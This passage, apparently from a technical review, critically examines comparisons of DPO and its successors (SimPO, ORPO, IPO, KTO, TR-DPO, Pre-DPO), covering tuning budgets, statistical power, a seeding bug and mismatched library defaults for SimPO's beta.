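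A fairer test would fix the search ranges in advance, make them equally generous, and plot the expected best score against the number of trials on several models. SimPO would have to search over $\gamma$ as well as $\beta$. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of the two for SimPO and five values of $\beta$ for DPO. A random draw from their grid may well favour SimPO, but someone first had to work out which ranges the grid should cover.

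### The same grid for seventeen algorithms

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, came closest to giving every method an identical budget. They compared seventeen algorithms by their count, including preference losses and reinforcement learning methods, in more than 3,500 training runs. For each algorithm, they searched three values of each of three hyperparameters, or 27 combinations per task. They chose the values after talking to the methods' inventors, which should have prevented the worst cases of poorly tuned baselines.

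The base model was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and the tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless replies. A larger Gemma model judged how often each trained model beat the SFT model:

| Method | Summaries (%) | Helpful and harmless replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
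| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

GRPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning methods that don't use PPO's extra value network. No other preference loss beat DPO on either task, and only IPO matched it on one.

These win rates come from 200 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The gap between DPO and KTO is probably real, but the order of the top few methods on each task could be due to chance. Spangher and colleagues also estimate that the judge was right only about 70 percent of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always wrote the better answer would win only about 70 percent of comparisons. Several methods are close to that ceiling, so real differences between them might not show up in the win rates.

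Trying the same number of settings for each method also doesn't guarantee that each one reached its best performance. About two thirds of the winning learning rates are $10^{-7}$, the lowest value in the grid, including DPO's on every task. Spangher and colleagues take this as evidence that cautious updates work well. It could just as well mean that the best rates are below the grid's minimum, some further below than others. Some of the winning rates are $5\times10^{-7}$, which isn't in the grid they describe, so the searches may not have been identical.

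Their DPO also differs from the usual one because it learned from preferences collected during training instead of a fixed set of pairs. The values they tried for its $\beta$ include zero, where the standard DPO loss has no gradient, so $\beta$ must mean something else in their code. Their results are better evidence about online training than about the objectives in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison.

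### When DPO gets the better search

Unequal tuning can also favour DPO. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) proposed a way to make preference data for mathematics by taking a correct step from a worked solution and replacing its digits with random ones to create the rejected answer. The paper's contribution was the data, and it used DPO throughout. It also compared DPO with three alternatives on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, using the 11-billion-parameter Falcon2 model.

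| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9 |
| IPO | 56.4 |
| SFT model | 55.4 |
| ORPO | 55.4 |
| KTO | 54.6 |

Lahlou and colleagues write that the variants did not improve on DPO even after extensive tuning of each. For DPO, they tuned the learning rate, the optimizer, the warmup, the number of epochs and $\beta$. For IPO and KTO, they searched over $\beta$ but kept the learning rate and single epoch that had worked best for DPO.

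ORPO had its own search over six values of $\lambda$ and three learning rates, and the lowest value of each performed best. The best learning rate, $10^{-8}$, is so small that training probably hardly changed the model, which would explain why ORPO's score is almost identical to the SFT model's. The grid also had no learning rates between $8\times10^{-8}$ and $8\times10^{-6}$, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found ORPO's best settings within that gap. The two teams trained differently, so the best rate here could be elsewhere, but because the search selected the lowest value of both $\lambda$ and the learning rate, it hasn't found ORPO's best performance.

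The team also chose settings by their accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which they used again for the final comparison. This inflates the score of whichever method had the most trials. DPO leads IPO by 2.5 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4, so a modest amount of selection could account for much of that lead. The experiment shows that DPO worked well on this data, but not that the other three objectives are worse.

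## What happens when every method gets the same fixed settings?

When researchers choose one configuration in advance and use it for every method, no method can benefit from a longer search or from picking the best of many runs. But a method can do worse because the configuration doesn't suit its loss function. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 preference objectives this way and found none that significantly beat DPO. This is weak evidence that the objectives are equally good, because a comparison with five runs per method can detect only large differences. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO. It did worse, but its settings were far outside their usual range.

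### Twenty variants and four model sizes

Li wrote a training framework, OXRL, in which 51 algorithms share the code for loading models, feeding data and scoring results. Switching from one preference loss to another changes only the loss calculation. This rules out a common problem in comparisons across papers, where two teams' code differs in ways that neither reports.

Li started with Qwen2.5 Instruct models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, had models generate preference pairs for the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and scored the trained models on its test problems. Every run lasted three epochs, with a peak learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a 10 percent warmup and a cosine decay. DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO used $\beta = 0.1$.

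The main test of objectives used the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds for each of 20 variants (counting DPO itself). These are eight of them:

| Variant | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
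| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| BetaDPO | 45.8 | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Eleven of the 19 alternatives scored above DPO and eight below. After a correction for the number of tests, only SimPO's difference from DPO was significant. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and compares the result to an earlier audit of image-generating GANs.

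A second experiment compared eight algorithms across the four model sizes, although not every algorithm ran at every size. SGRPO in this table is a version of the reinforcement learning method GRPO:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
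| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | | |

The other two algorithms were also GRPO variants. One of them, CISPO, reduced the smallest model's score to 0.15 percent, and the KL divergence stopped being a valid number. This failure probably comes from the settings or the code, not from the idea behind the method.

### Does the ranking really reverse at 7 billion parameters?

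Among the trained models in the table, SimPO was the worst at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters, while SFT went from first at 3 billion to last at 7 billion. Li attributes this reversal to model size, but much of it depends on the grading method. Strict grading, used in the table, counts a correct answer only if it is in the expected format. Flexible grading also accepts a correct number in other formats.

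| 7B model | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

With flexible grading, DPO comes first and SimPO comes fourth out of five. Li attributes SimPO's higher strict score to unusually good formatting, but SimPO may instead keep writing after it has answered. Flexible grading normally takes the last number in the output, so a correct, properly formatted answer followed by more text can pass the strict test and fail the flexible one.

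Even with strict grading, SimPO leads DPO by only 2.0 points. The choice of test problems alone gives that difference a standard error of about 1.4 points.

The 3-billion-parameter results depend even more on format. The untrained model scored 10.7 percent with strict grading but 62.9 percent with flexible grading. After training, the flexible scores were 44.3 percent for SFT, 42.9 for DPO and 40.6 for SimPO. SFT and DPO improved the strict score but made the model about 20 points worse at reaching the right number.

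The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO at 3 billion parameters with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and found little difference. SimPO scored exactly 6.90 percent both times, and SFT's first full run matched its LoRA run at 18.04 percent. Two different ways of training seldom produce scores that match to the second decimal, so these runs need checking before they can rule LoRA out. Li did not run full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters.

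Algorithms that differed widely on GSM8K scored almost the same on other tests. Among five 1.5-billion-parameter models, the gap between the best and worst was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods on MATH could be due to chance. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the gap in average scores was 0.47 points.

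Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. The general benchmarks provide little evidence about how the objectives differ, though, because training on GSM8K hardly affected those scores. Every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one. On GSM8K itself, more than half of the 19.3-point gap comes from SimPO's low score.

### What β = 0.1 does to SimPO

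SimPO's $\beta$ multiplies a per-token average, whereas DPO's multiplies a total over the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a SimPO $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the difference in total log-probability by $0.1/200 = 0.0005$, and a $\beta$ of 2.0 multiplies it by 0.01, a normal value for DPO. Giving both methods $\beta = 0.1$ therefore makes their settings very different.

Let $\delta$ be the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the other answer's. SimPO's loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\delta - \gamma)$, and the pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\delta)$. Li used $\gamma = 0.5$. The table compares these settings with the ones that Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-Base:

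| Gap per token $\delta$ | Loss ($\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$) | Weight | Loss ($\beta = 2.0$, $\gamma = 1.0$) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

At $\beta = 2.0$, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 0.5 counts more than three times as much as a pair that it ranks correctly by 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two count almost equally. The margin also becomes extreme at $\beta = 0.1$, because the scaled gap reaches $\gamma$ only when $\delta = \gamma/\beta = 5$. At that point, the preferred answer's tokens are on average about 148 times as probable as the other answer's. In the four main set-ups of Meng and colleagues, $\gamma/\beta$ was between 0.12 and 0.8. *ξ-DPO* treats a gap of 0.5 as large.

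A small $\beta$ shrinks the gradients, but Adam cancels most of that change, so training doesn't slow down much. The loss then pushes nearly equally on every pair, widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses even when the model already ranks them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues had found that DPO without its pair weights could make a model degenerate, and SimPO also lacks a reference model to limit how far the trained model drifts.

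An experiment in *ξ-DPO* shows how much damage such settings can do. The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO on pairs with small score gaps, keeping $\beta$ at 2. Raising the margin $\gamma$ from 1 to 6 cut the model's win rate from 49.5 to 3.2 percent. At the higher margin, a pair's weight falls only from 0.998 to 0.982 as its score gap grows from 0 to 1, so the pairs again count almost equally. On pairs with large score gaps, with $\beta = 10$, the same change in $\gamma$ made almost no difference.

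The low $\beta$ is therefore a plausible reason for SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters, but it can't be the only one, because SimPO had the same $\beta$ at 7 billion parameters and improved on the untrained model by ten points with strict grading. Rerunning the smaller model with $\beta$ between 2 and 20 would show how much of the 11.5-point deficit is due to this setting. The upper end of that range is worth trying because Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 20 worked best for SimPO on mathematics with larger Qwen2.5 models.

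AlphaPO, the second-worst variant, generalizes SimPO's score and may have had a similar problem.

### Whose default is 0.1?

Li says each of the 20 variants ran with its published default settings, but that isn't true of SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommended $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 for it.

The value may come from a software library. *CPO Trainer*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for the TRL library, lists defaults of $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and three epochs, all of which match the settings in OXRL. The trainer was built for CPO, an objective that doesn't divide by length. It also offers SimPO as an option, and someone who switches to it without changing other settings keeps CPO's $\beta$.

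Other libraries have different defaults:

| Library | Default $\beta$ for SimPO | Default $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| torchtune | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Swift | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The torchtune values come from *SimPOLoss*, PyTorch's reference page for its version of the loss. Swift avoids the problem by giving CPO and SimPO separate $\beta$ defaults, 0.1 and 2.0. A comparison "at default settings" can use values of $\beta$ that differ by a factor of 20, depending on the library.

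A shared $\beta$ of 0.1 isn't neutral for DPO either. *ξ-DPO* reprints results from an earlier paper that tested DPO on two kinds of data. On pairs with small score gaps, 0.1 was the best value tested, with a win rate of 43 percent, compared with 33 percent at $\beta = 0.5$. On pairs with large gaps, it was by far the worst, with a win rate of 7 percent, compared with 31 percent at 0.5.

### What "not significant" means with five seeds

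With a standard deviation of 2.3 points and five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

$$2.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{5}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

ORPO's scores varied less than that, so the standard error of its lead over DPO is only about 1.05 points. The lead is 4.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. In a study comparing only ORPO and DPO, this would have counted as a significant gain.

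Li ran 19 comparisons and therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Each $p$-value had to be below 0.0026. Without a correction, 19 tests would produce about one false positive on average even if every variant were identical to DPO. But with only five runs per method, the stricter threshold makes real improvements hard to detect. A variant with DPO's standard deviation had to lead by about 6 points to pass. Even if its true advantage were as large as ORPO's measured lead, it would pass only about one time in five.

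Li states that the design had 80 percent power to detect effects of 1.0 point or more, which would mean that four out of five such effects would be found. The paper equates 1.0 point with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.8, where $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2.27, though, 1.0 point is a $d$ of only 0.44. Standard power calculations for five runs against five give a very different picture:

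| Test | $d$ needed for 80 percent power | In accuracy points |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, threshold 0.05 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 19 comparisons, threshold 0.0026 | 3.4 | 7.7 |

A true advantage of 1 point would pass the corrected test less than 1 percent of the time. So the study could detect a failure as large as SimPO's, but not gains of the size most papers on new objectives report.

To show that two methods perform about equally, the confidence interval for their difference must fit entirely inside a range small enough to ignore, such as one point either way. A non-significant result doesn't establish this. KTO's measured difference from DPO is 0.7 points, but the interval runs from about −2.5 to 3.9. Every interval in this comparison extends at least 2.7 points to either side of the estimate, so none of the 19 variants can be shown to be within one point of DPO.

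There is also outside evidence for ORPO's lead. Meng and colleagues measured the GSM8K accuracy of each of their models after training on chat data. ORPO scored highest in both Base set-ups, with 42.2 percent against DPO's 21.8 on Mistral and 50.0 percent against 38.7 on Llama 3. They suspect that the SFT term in ORPO's loss protects mathematical ability. Li's results fit this explanation, since plain SFT beat every method except reinforcement learning at 1.5 billion parameters. DPOP, the second-best variant, is designed to stop the preferred answer from becoming less probable.

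ORPO did worse than DPO on GSM8K in the Mistral-Instruct set-up, however, so the advantage isn't universal.

### Five seeds that may have been one

Li discovered after the first experiments that changing the seed had no effect on most runs. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training data, has its own seed. That seed is 0 by default, and OXRL didn't change it. Every run of a method therefore trained on the same data in the same order and made identical updates. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18 percent with each of three seeds.

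Li disclosed the bug, fixed it and retrained five methods with three working seeds each:

| 1.5B model | Before the fix (%) | Mean after the fix (%) | Range after the fix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 54.4 | 53.9 to 55.2 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.2 | 52.0 to 52.5 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 48.9 to 53.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.1 | 48.2 to 49.6 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 38.7 | 36.9 to 41.1 |

The ranking stayed the same, but the score gaps between methods changed. For both DPO and SimPO, the original score was higher than all three new ones. Using one fixed data order had inflated DPO's score by about 2 points and SimPO's by nearly 5, which is more than the gap between many of the variants.

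The correction also undermines one of the paper's main numbers. Li attributes about 1 point to the choice of loss function and about 50 to model size. The paper supports the 1-point figure with a spread of 1.2 points among DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5 billion parameters, but that spread comes from the runs before the correction. In the corrected runs, the spread is 3.2 points.

The bug's effect on the 20-variant experiment is less clear. Li reports that 12 of the variants ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler. If a variant's training was identical across seeds, its five models should be identical too, and should get the same score with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. Yet all 20 variants have a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points.

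Small numerical differences during evaluation are unlikely to explain the variation, because the three DPO scores in the other experiment were identical. The results might mix runs from before and after the fix, or the recorded losses might not reflect the final models, but finding out would require the raw logs.

The explanation matters because the significance tests assume five independent training runs per variant. If an affected variant had only one training run and five noisy evaluations, its standard deviation doesn't measure how much the result would change with another data order. If DPO is among the 12, the problem affects all 19 comparisons, since each uses DPO's scores.

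The standard deviations in the size comparison are also too small because Li divided by the number of runs, whereas the usual estimate from a sample divides by one less than that. At 3 billion parameters, DPO's two runs scored 16.45 and 12.43 percent. The paper gives a standard deviation of 2.0, but the usual formula gives 2.8.

### Are default settings a fair test?

Li defends the fixed settings by arguing that they reflect how practitioners use these methods and that tuning 20 variants would multiply the number of runs. The first point is reasonable, since many people do run a library's methods without tuning them. Anyone who turns on SimPO in TRL and leaves $\beta$ at 0.1 should take the 1.5-billion-parameter result as a warning, but it doesn't show how SimPO performs with the settings its inventors recommend.

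The cost of tuning was a smaller obstacle than it sounds. The 100 variant runs took about 30 hours on one H100 processor. Trying 12 settings for each of the 20 variants, then repeating each winner with five seeds, would take 340 runs. Including evaluation, that comes to roughly 190 hours, or about \$570 at the \$3 an hour that Li assumes. The whole study cost about \$705. (A search at 7 billion parameters would be much more expensive, since each run there took five to eight hours.)

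Li also argues that tuning probably wouldn't change the conclusion, because no variant won even though the top one, ORPO, had a $d$ above 2. But the large $d$ is evidence against this argument, because it means ORPO's measured lead was more than twice the typical variation between runs. That is a reason to test ORPO again with more seeds.

Like the shared $\beta$, the shared learning rate and training length are choices. The listed settings imply about 50 weight updates per epoch, or 150 in the whole run, with eight prompts per update. At a peak learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a run that short may end well before some objectives reach their best performance, which would favour the objective that improves fastest at the start.

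A method's score at fixed settings shows only the minimum it can achieve. ORPO can reach at least 53.9 percent on this task, but SimPO might do better than its 38.2 percent with other settings. When Gorbatovski and colleagues searched over settings for each method, SimPO performed about as well as DPO on chat.

We can test a ranking by checking whether it reappears when another team tunes every method. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on Mistral 7B without repeating runs across seeds. They fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback, as Meng and colleagues did in their Mistral-Base set-up. KTO came first in every category except MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where all four methods scored slightly below the SFT model.

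Part of that ranking held after tuning. In the tuned Mistral-Base runs, KTO beat DPO by 38.5 to 21.8 percent on the math benchmark GSM8K and by 56.6 to 53.1 percent on TruthfulQA. But DPO was ahead on MT-Bench, where Saeidi and colleagues had found KTO best. KTO's lead in math also depended on the starting model, since DPO beat it on GSM8K by 40.3 to 38.8 percent with Mistral-Instruct.

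## Do gains from restarts, updated reference models and extra epochs survive equal training?

Some successors to DPO change the training procedure as much as the loss. They train in several rounds, feed in the data in stages or replace the reference model along the way. Only part of their reported gains survives a fair comparison. Training in stages brought no gain when the data came in random order. Well-tuned DPO scores almost as high as a version that keeps updating its reference model. A second run guided by a first one beat a longer run of plain DPO by only a few points, and the longer run may have been poorly tuned.

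### What changes along with the idea

In iterative DPO, the current model writes new answers, a judge marks the better ones, DPO trains the model on those preferences, and the cycle repeats. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies this cycle to individual reasoning steps, with new preference pairs each time.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs no judge because it always treats the answer in the SFT dataset as better than the model's own. Its loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference.

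Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, proposed SPPO, in which a small preference model judges the model's own answers. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) writes out SPPO's update, in which the previous round's model both supplies the answers and serves as the reference. With the constant that Wu and colleagues substitute for the normalizing term, the loss on a pair is

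$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\beta\rho_w - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\beta\rho_l + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

SPPO is therefore pointwise. Its target gap between the two log-ratios is $1/\beta$, and each new round adds another $1/\beta$ to that target.

The other three methods use a fixed set of pairs. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits the data into stages and uses the model from each stage as the reference for the next. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during a single run. Pre-DPO trains a model once, then uses it as the reference for a second run that starts from the original SFT model.

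| Method | Reference model | Data | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Usually the previous round's model | New answers each round | More updates, usually a new schedule |
| SPIN | Previous round's model | New rejected answers each round | Two epochs per round, and twice as many pairs from the second round on |
| SPPO | Previous round's model | New answers each round | More rounds, a different loss |
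| sDPO | Previous stage's model | A different part of the dataset in each stage | Easy data before hard data |
| TR-DPO | Current model, copied or blended in | Same pairs | One more hyperparameter |
| Pre-DPO | Finished model from a first run | Same pairs | A whole extra run and a second search |

### How much learning rate does a second round add?

UltraFeedback's 61,135 pairs make about 478 updates at a batch size of 128. If the learning rate falls linearly from $5\times10^{-7}$ to zero, it averages half its peak, so its sum over one round is

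$$478 \times \frac{5\times10^{-7}}{2} \approx 1.2\times10^{-4}$$

| Training | Updates | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| One round from $5\times10^{-7}$ | 478 | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ |
| Two rounds, each from $5\times10^{-7}$ | 956 | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ |
| One long run from $5\times10^{-7}$ | 956 | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ |
| One round from $10^{-6}$ | 478 | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ |

The fair control for two rounds is the long run, which has the same number of updates and the same summed learning rate but no restart. A single round starting at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is also worth trying, since it reaches the same sum with half the compute. A team that never tried that rate could credit the second round with a gain that a higher learning rate would have produced.

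The long run puts three quarters of its summed learning rate in the first half of training, whereas two equal rounds split the sum evenly. New data added halfway through therefore get half of the total with a restart but only a quarter without one.

This confound doesn't affect every method. Kim and colleagues split the data without repeating any of it across stages, so restarting the learning rate from the same peak would leave the sum unchanged, though they don't say whether it restarts. TR-DPO trains for one epoch with a single linear decay. In Pre-DPO, the second run starts over from the SFT model, so the final model has had only one epoch of preference training.

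### Why a new reference model resembles a smaller β

Suppose DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has widened a pair's gap $\Delta$ to 50. The pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to 0.007, so the model has nearly stopped learning from it. If the reference model is then replaced with a copy of the current model, both log-ratios become zero, so $\Delta$ returns to 0 and the weight rises to 0.5. For a few updates Adam still divides by the older, smaller gradients, so its steps are larger than usual, much as they are after a learning rate restart.

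Right after a reset, every pair also has the same weight, whether or not the model has learned it. At $\beta = 0.1$, an unlearned pair with a gap of −10 normally gets 109 times the weight of a learned pair with a gap of 50.

The exact solution to the RLHF problem makes the link with $\beta$ clearer. If each round reaches its optimum and the reward $r$ stays the same, then

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

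Two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.05$. In practice the match is approximate, because real runs stop well before the optimum and new data can change the reward.

SPIN is an exception to this pattern. Its rejected answers change as the model improves, so more rounds don't keep multiplying a fixed reward. Chen and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, each round moves the model towards the distribution of the SFT answers, and that training stops once the two match.

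Weight extrapolation, the idea behind a method called ExPO, is a cheap way to check whether a DPO model is simply undertrained. It involves no further training. It takes the weights before and after DPO and continues along the line between them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{DPO}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}})$$

For small changes, extrapolation multiplies every shift in log-probability by about $1 + \alpha$. Dividing $\beta$ by $1 + \alpha$ does the same to the exact solution. With $\alpha = 1$, extrapolation, a second round and a halved $\beta$ therefore all have roughly the same target model. If extrapolation raises the score, the DPO run probably changed the model too little, but the cause could be too few updates, too low a learning rate or too large a $\beta$. Choosing $\alpha$ by benchmark score also adds a round of tuning that the original DPO run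 didn't get.

There is a limit to how far a model can usefully move. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at five values of $\beta$ and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B (%) | Tulu 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
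| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate |

Lowering $\beta$ from the usual 0.1 gained up to 2.2 points on Mistral, but lowering it one step past the best value lost more than that. Tuning $\beta$ also reversed a published ranking in which ORPO, at 14.7 percent, beat Zephyr, a well-known DPO model trained at $\beta = 0.1$. ORPO loses to the DPO model trained at $\beta = 0.01$.

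### Updating the reference model during a run

TR-DPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the reference model, since it adds no data, epochs or restarts. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested a hard update, which copies the current model into the reference model every $\tau$ steps, and a soft update, which blends a fraction $\alpha$ of the current weights into the reference model at every step. They also applied both to IPO and KTO.

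On Llama 3 8B, trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback, updating the reference model every 32 steps gave DPO a length-controlled win rate of 27.7 percent, against 18.2 percent for the DPO baseline. But the two runs started from different weights, because Gorbatovski and colleagues trained their own SFT model and copied the baseline scores from Meng and colleagues.

The same group's later comparison of eight objectives supplies a better baseline. They used nearly the same recipe there, with a fixed reference model and a search over $\beta$ and the learning rate:

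| Training | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | IPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | DPO, Arena-Hard (%) | IPO, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, copied scores | 18.2 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 17.8 |
| Reference updated every 32 steps | 27.7 | 28.1 | 20.2 | 21.1 |
| Fixed reference, tuned later | 26.8 | 28.2 | 19.0 | 19.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, tuning alone recovers nearly all of the gain for DPO and all of it for IPO. The later runs used Llama 3.1 and started from a slightly better SFT model (10.3 percent instead of 8.5), so updating the reference model could still add two or three points, though a benefit of ten or more is implausible.

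The effect of the update interval also fits the idea that resets act like a smaller $\beta$:

| Steps between updates | Updates in the run | DPO (%) | IPO (%) | KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| 128 | 3 | 21.7 | 21.6 | 20.2 |
| 64 | 7 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 20.3 |
| 32 | 14 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 16.5 |
| 16 | 29 | 26.4 | 25.1 | 11.8 |

DPO and IPO scores rose and then fell as the reference model was updated more often, and training became unstable when updates were less than 16 steps apart. Liu and colleagues saw a similar rise and collapse when they lowered $\beta$ with a fixed reference model.

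The soft-update results are harder to explain. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the reference model moves a tenth of the way toward the current model at each step, so it trails a steadily moving model by nine steps. That is close to the average lag with a hard update every 16 steps, yet DPO scored 17.2 percent with the soft update and 26.4 percent with the hard one. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the lag should be only a quarter of a step. That should make training less stable than at the hard intervals that failed, but the run scored 27.3 percent. Perhaps low-precision weights rounded away the smaller updates, or the soft updates ran less often than the paper states. The sweep also lacks a baseline run with $\alpha = 0$, which is ordinary DPO.

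The experiments on Pythia, an older family of models, are better matched, because Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the baselines themselves. They compared TR-DPO with DPO at the same $\beta$ for three model sizes, two tasks and both kinds of update. GPT-4 judged responses to 500 prompts in each comparison. TR-DPO won eight of the twelve comparisons and lost four, including both tasks with the soft update at 6.9 billion parameters.

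Some of the gains can't have much to do with updating the reference model. The paper's headline gains on summarizing Reddit posts are 8.4 points for DPO, 14.3 for IPO and 15 for KTO, all at 6.9 billion parameters with an update every 512 steps. Under the listed settings, one epoch on that dataset has only 573 steps, so the reference model changed once, 61 steps before the end. By then the learning rate had dropped to about 13 percent of its peak, and the remaining steps made up less than 2 percent of the learning rate summed over the whole run. A change that late could hardly have produced gains that large. Differences between training runs are a likelier cause, unless the actual settings differed from the listed ones.

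The best evidence for a real effect comes from a sweep over $\beta$ on Pythia 2.8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained DPO and TR-DPO at several values, measured how far each model had drifted from the SFT model, and had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The two methods scored alike at small drifts, but DPO's scores began to fall at a smaller drift than TR-DPO's, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. They conclude that lowering $\beta$ isn't enough to match TR-DPO. That seems right for this task, although they had already tuned $\alpha$ and $\tau$ on it and kept the learning rate at $10^{-6}$ throughout.

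### A second run guided by the first

*Pre-DPO* includes the control that most of these methods lack, a run of plain DPO with the same computing budget. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B Base (%) | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one epoch | 10.5 | 36.3 |
| DPO, two epochs | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Pre-DPO | 12.5 | 39.3 |

The second epoch had little effect on plain DPO, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. But the team reports no separate hyperparameter search for the two-epoch runs, whereas Pre-DPO's second run was tuned with the same search as the original DPO run. The best $\beta$ and learning rate depend on training length, so a tuned two-epoch run might close some of the remaining gap of 1.5 to 4.1 points.

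Pre-DPO's effect on the pairs' weights partly resembles that of a smaller $\beta$. Suppose the first run widened a pair's gap by 100. When the second run starts, the new model's gap is 100 smaller than its reference's, so at $\beta = 0.05$ the pair's weight is 0.99. The weight falls to 0.5 only after the new model has also widened the gap by 100. In ordinary DPO at the same $\beta$, the weight would be 0.007 by that point.

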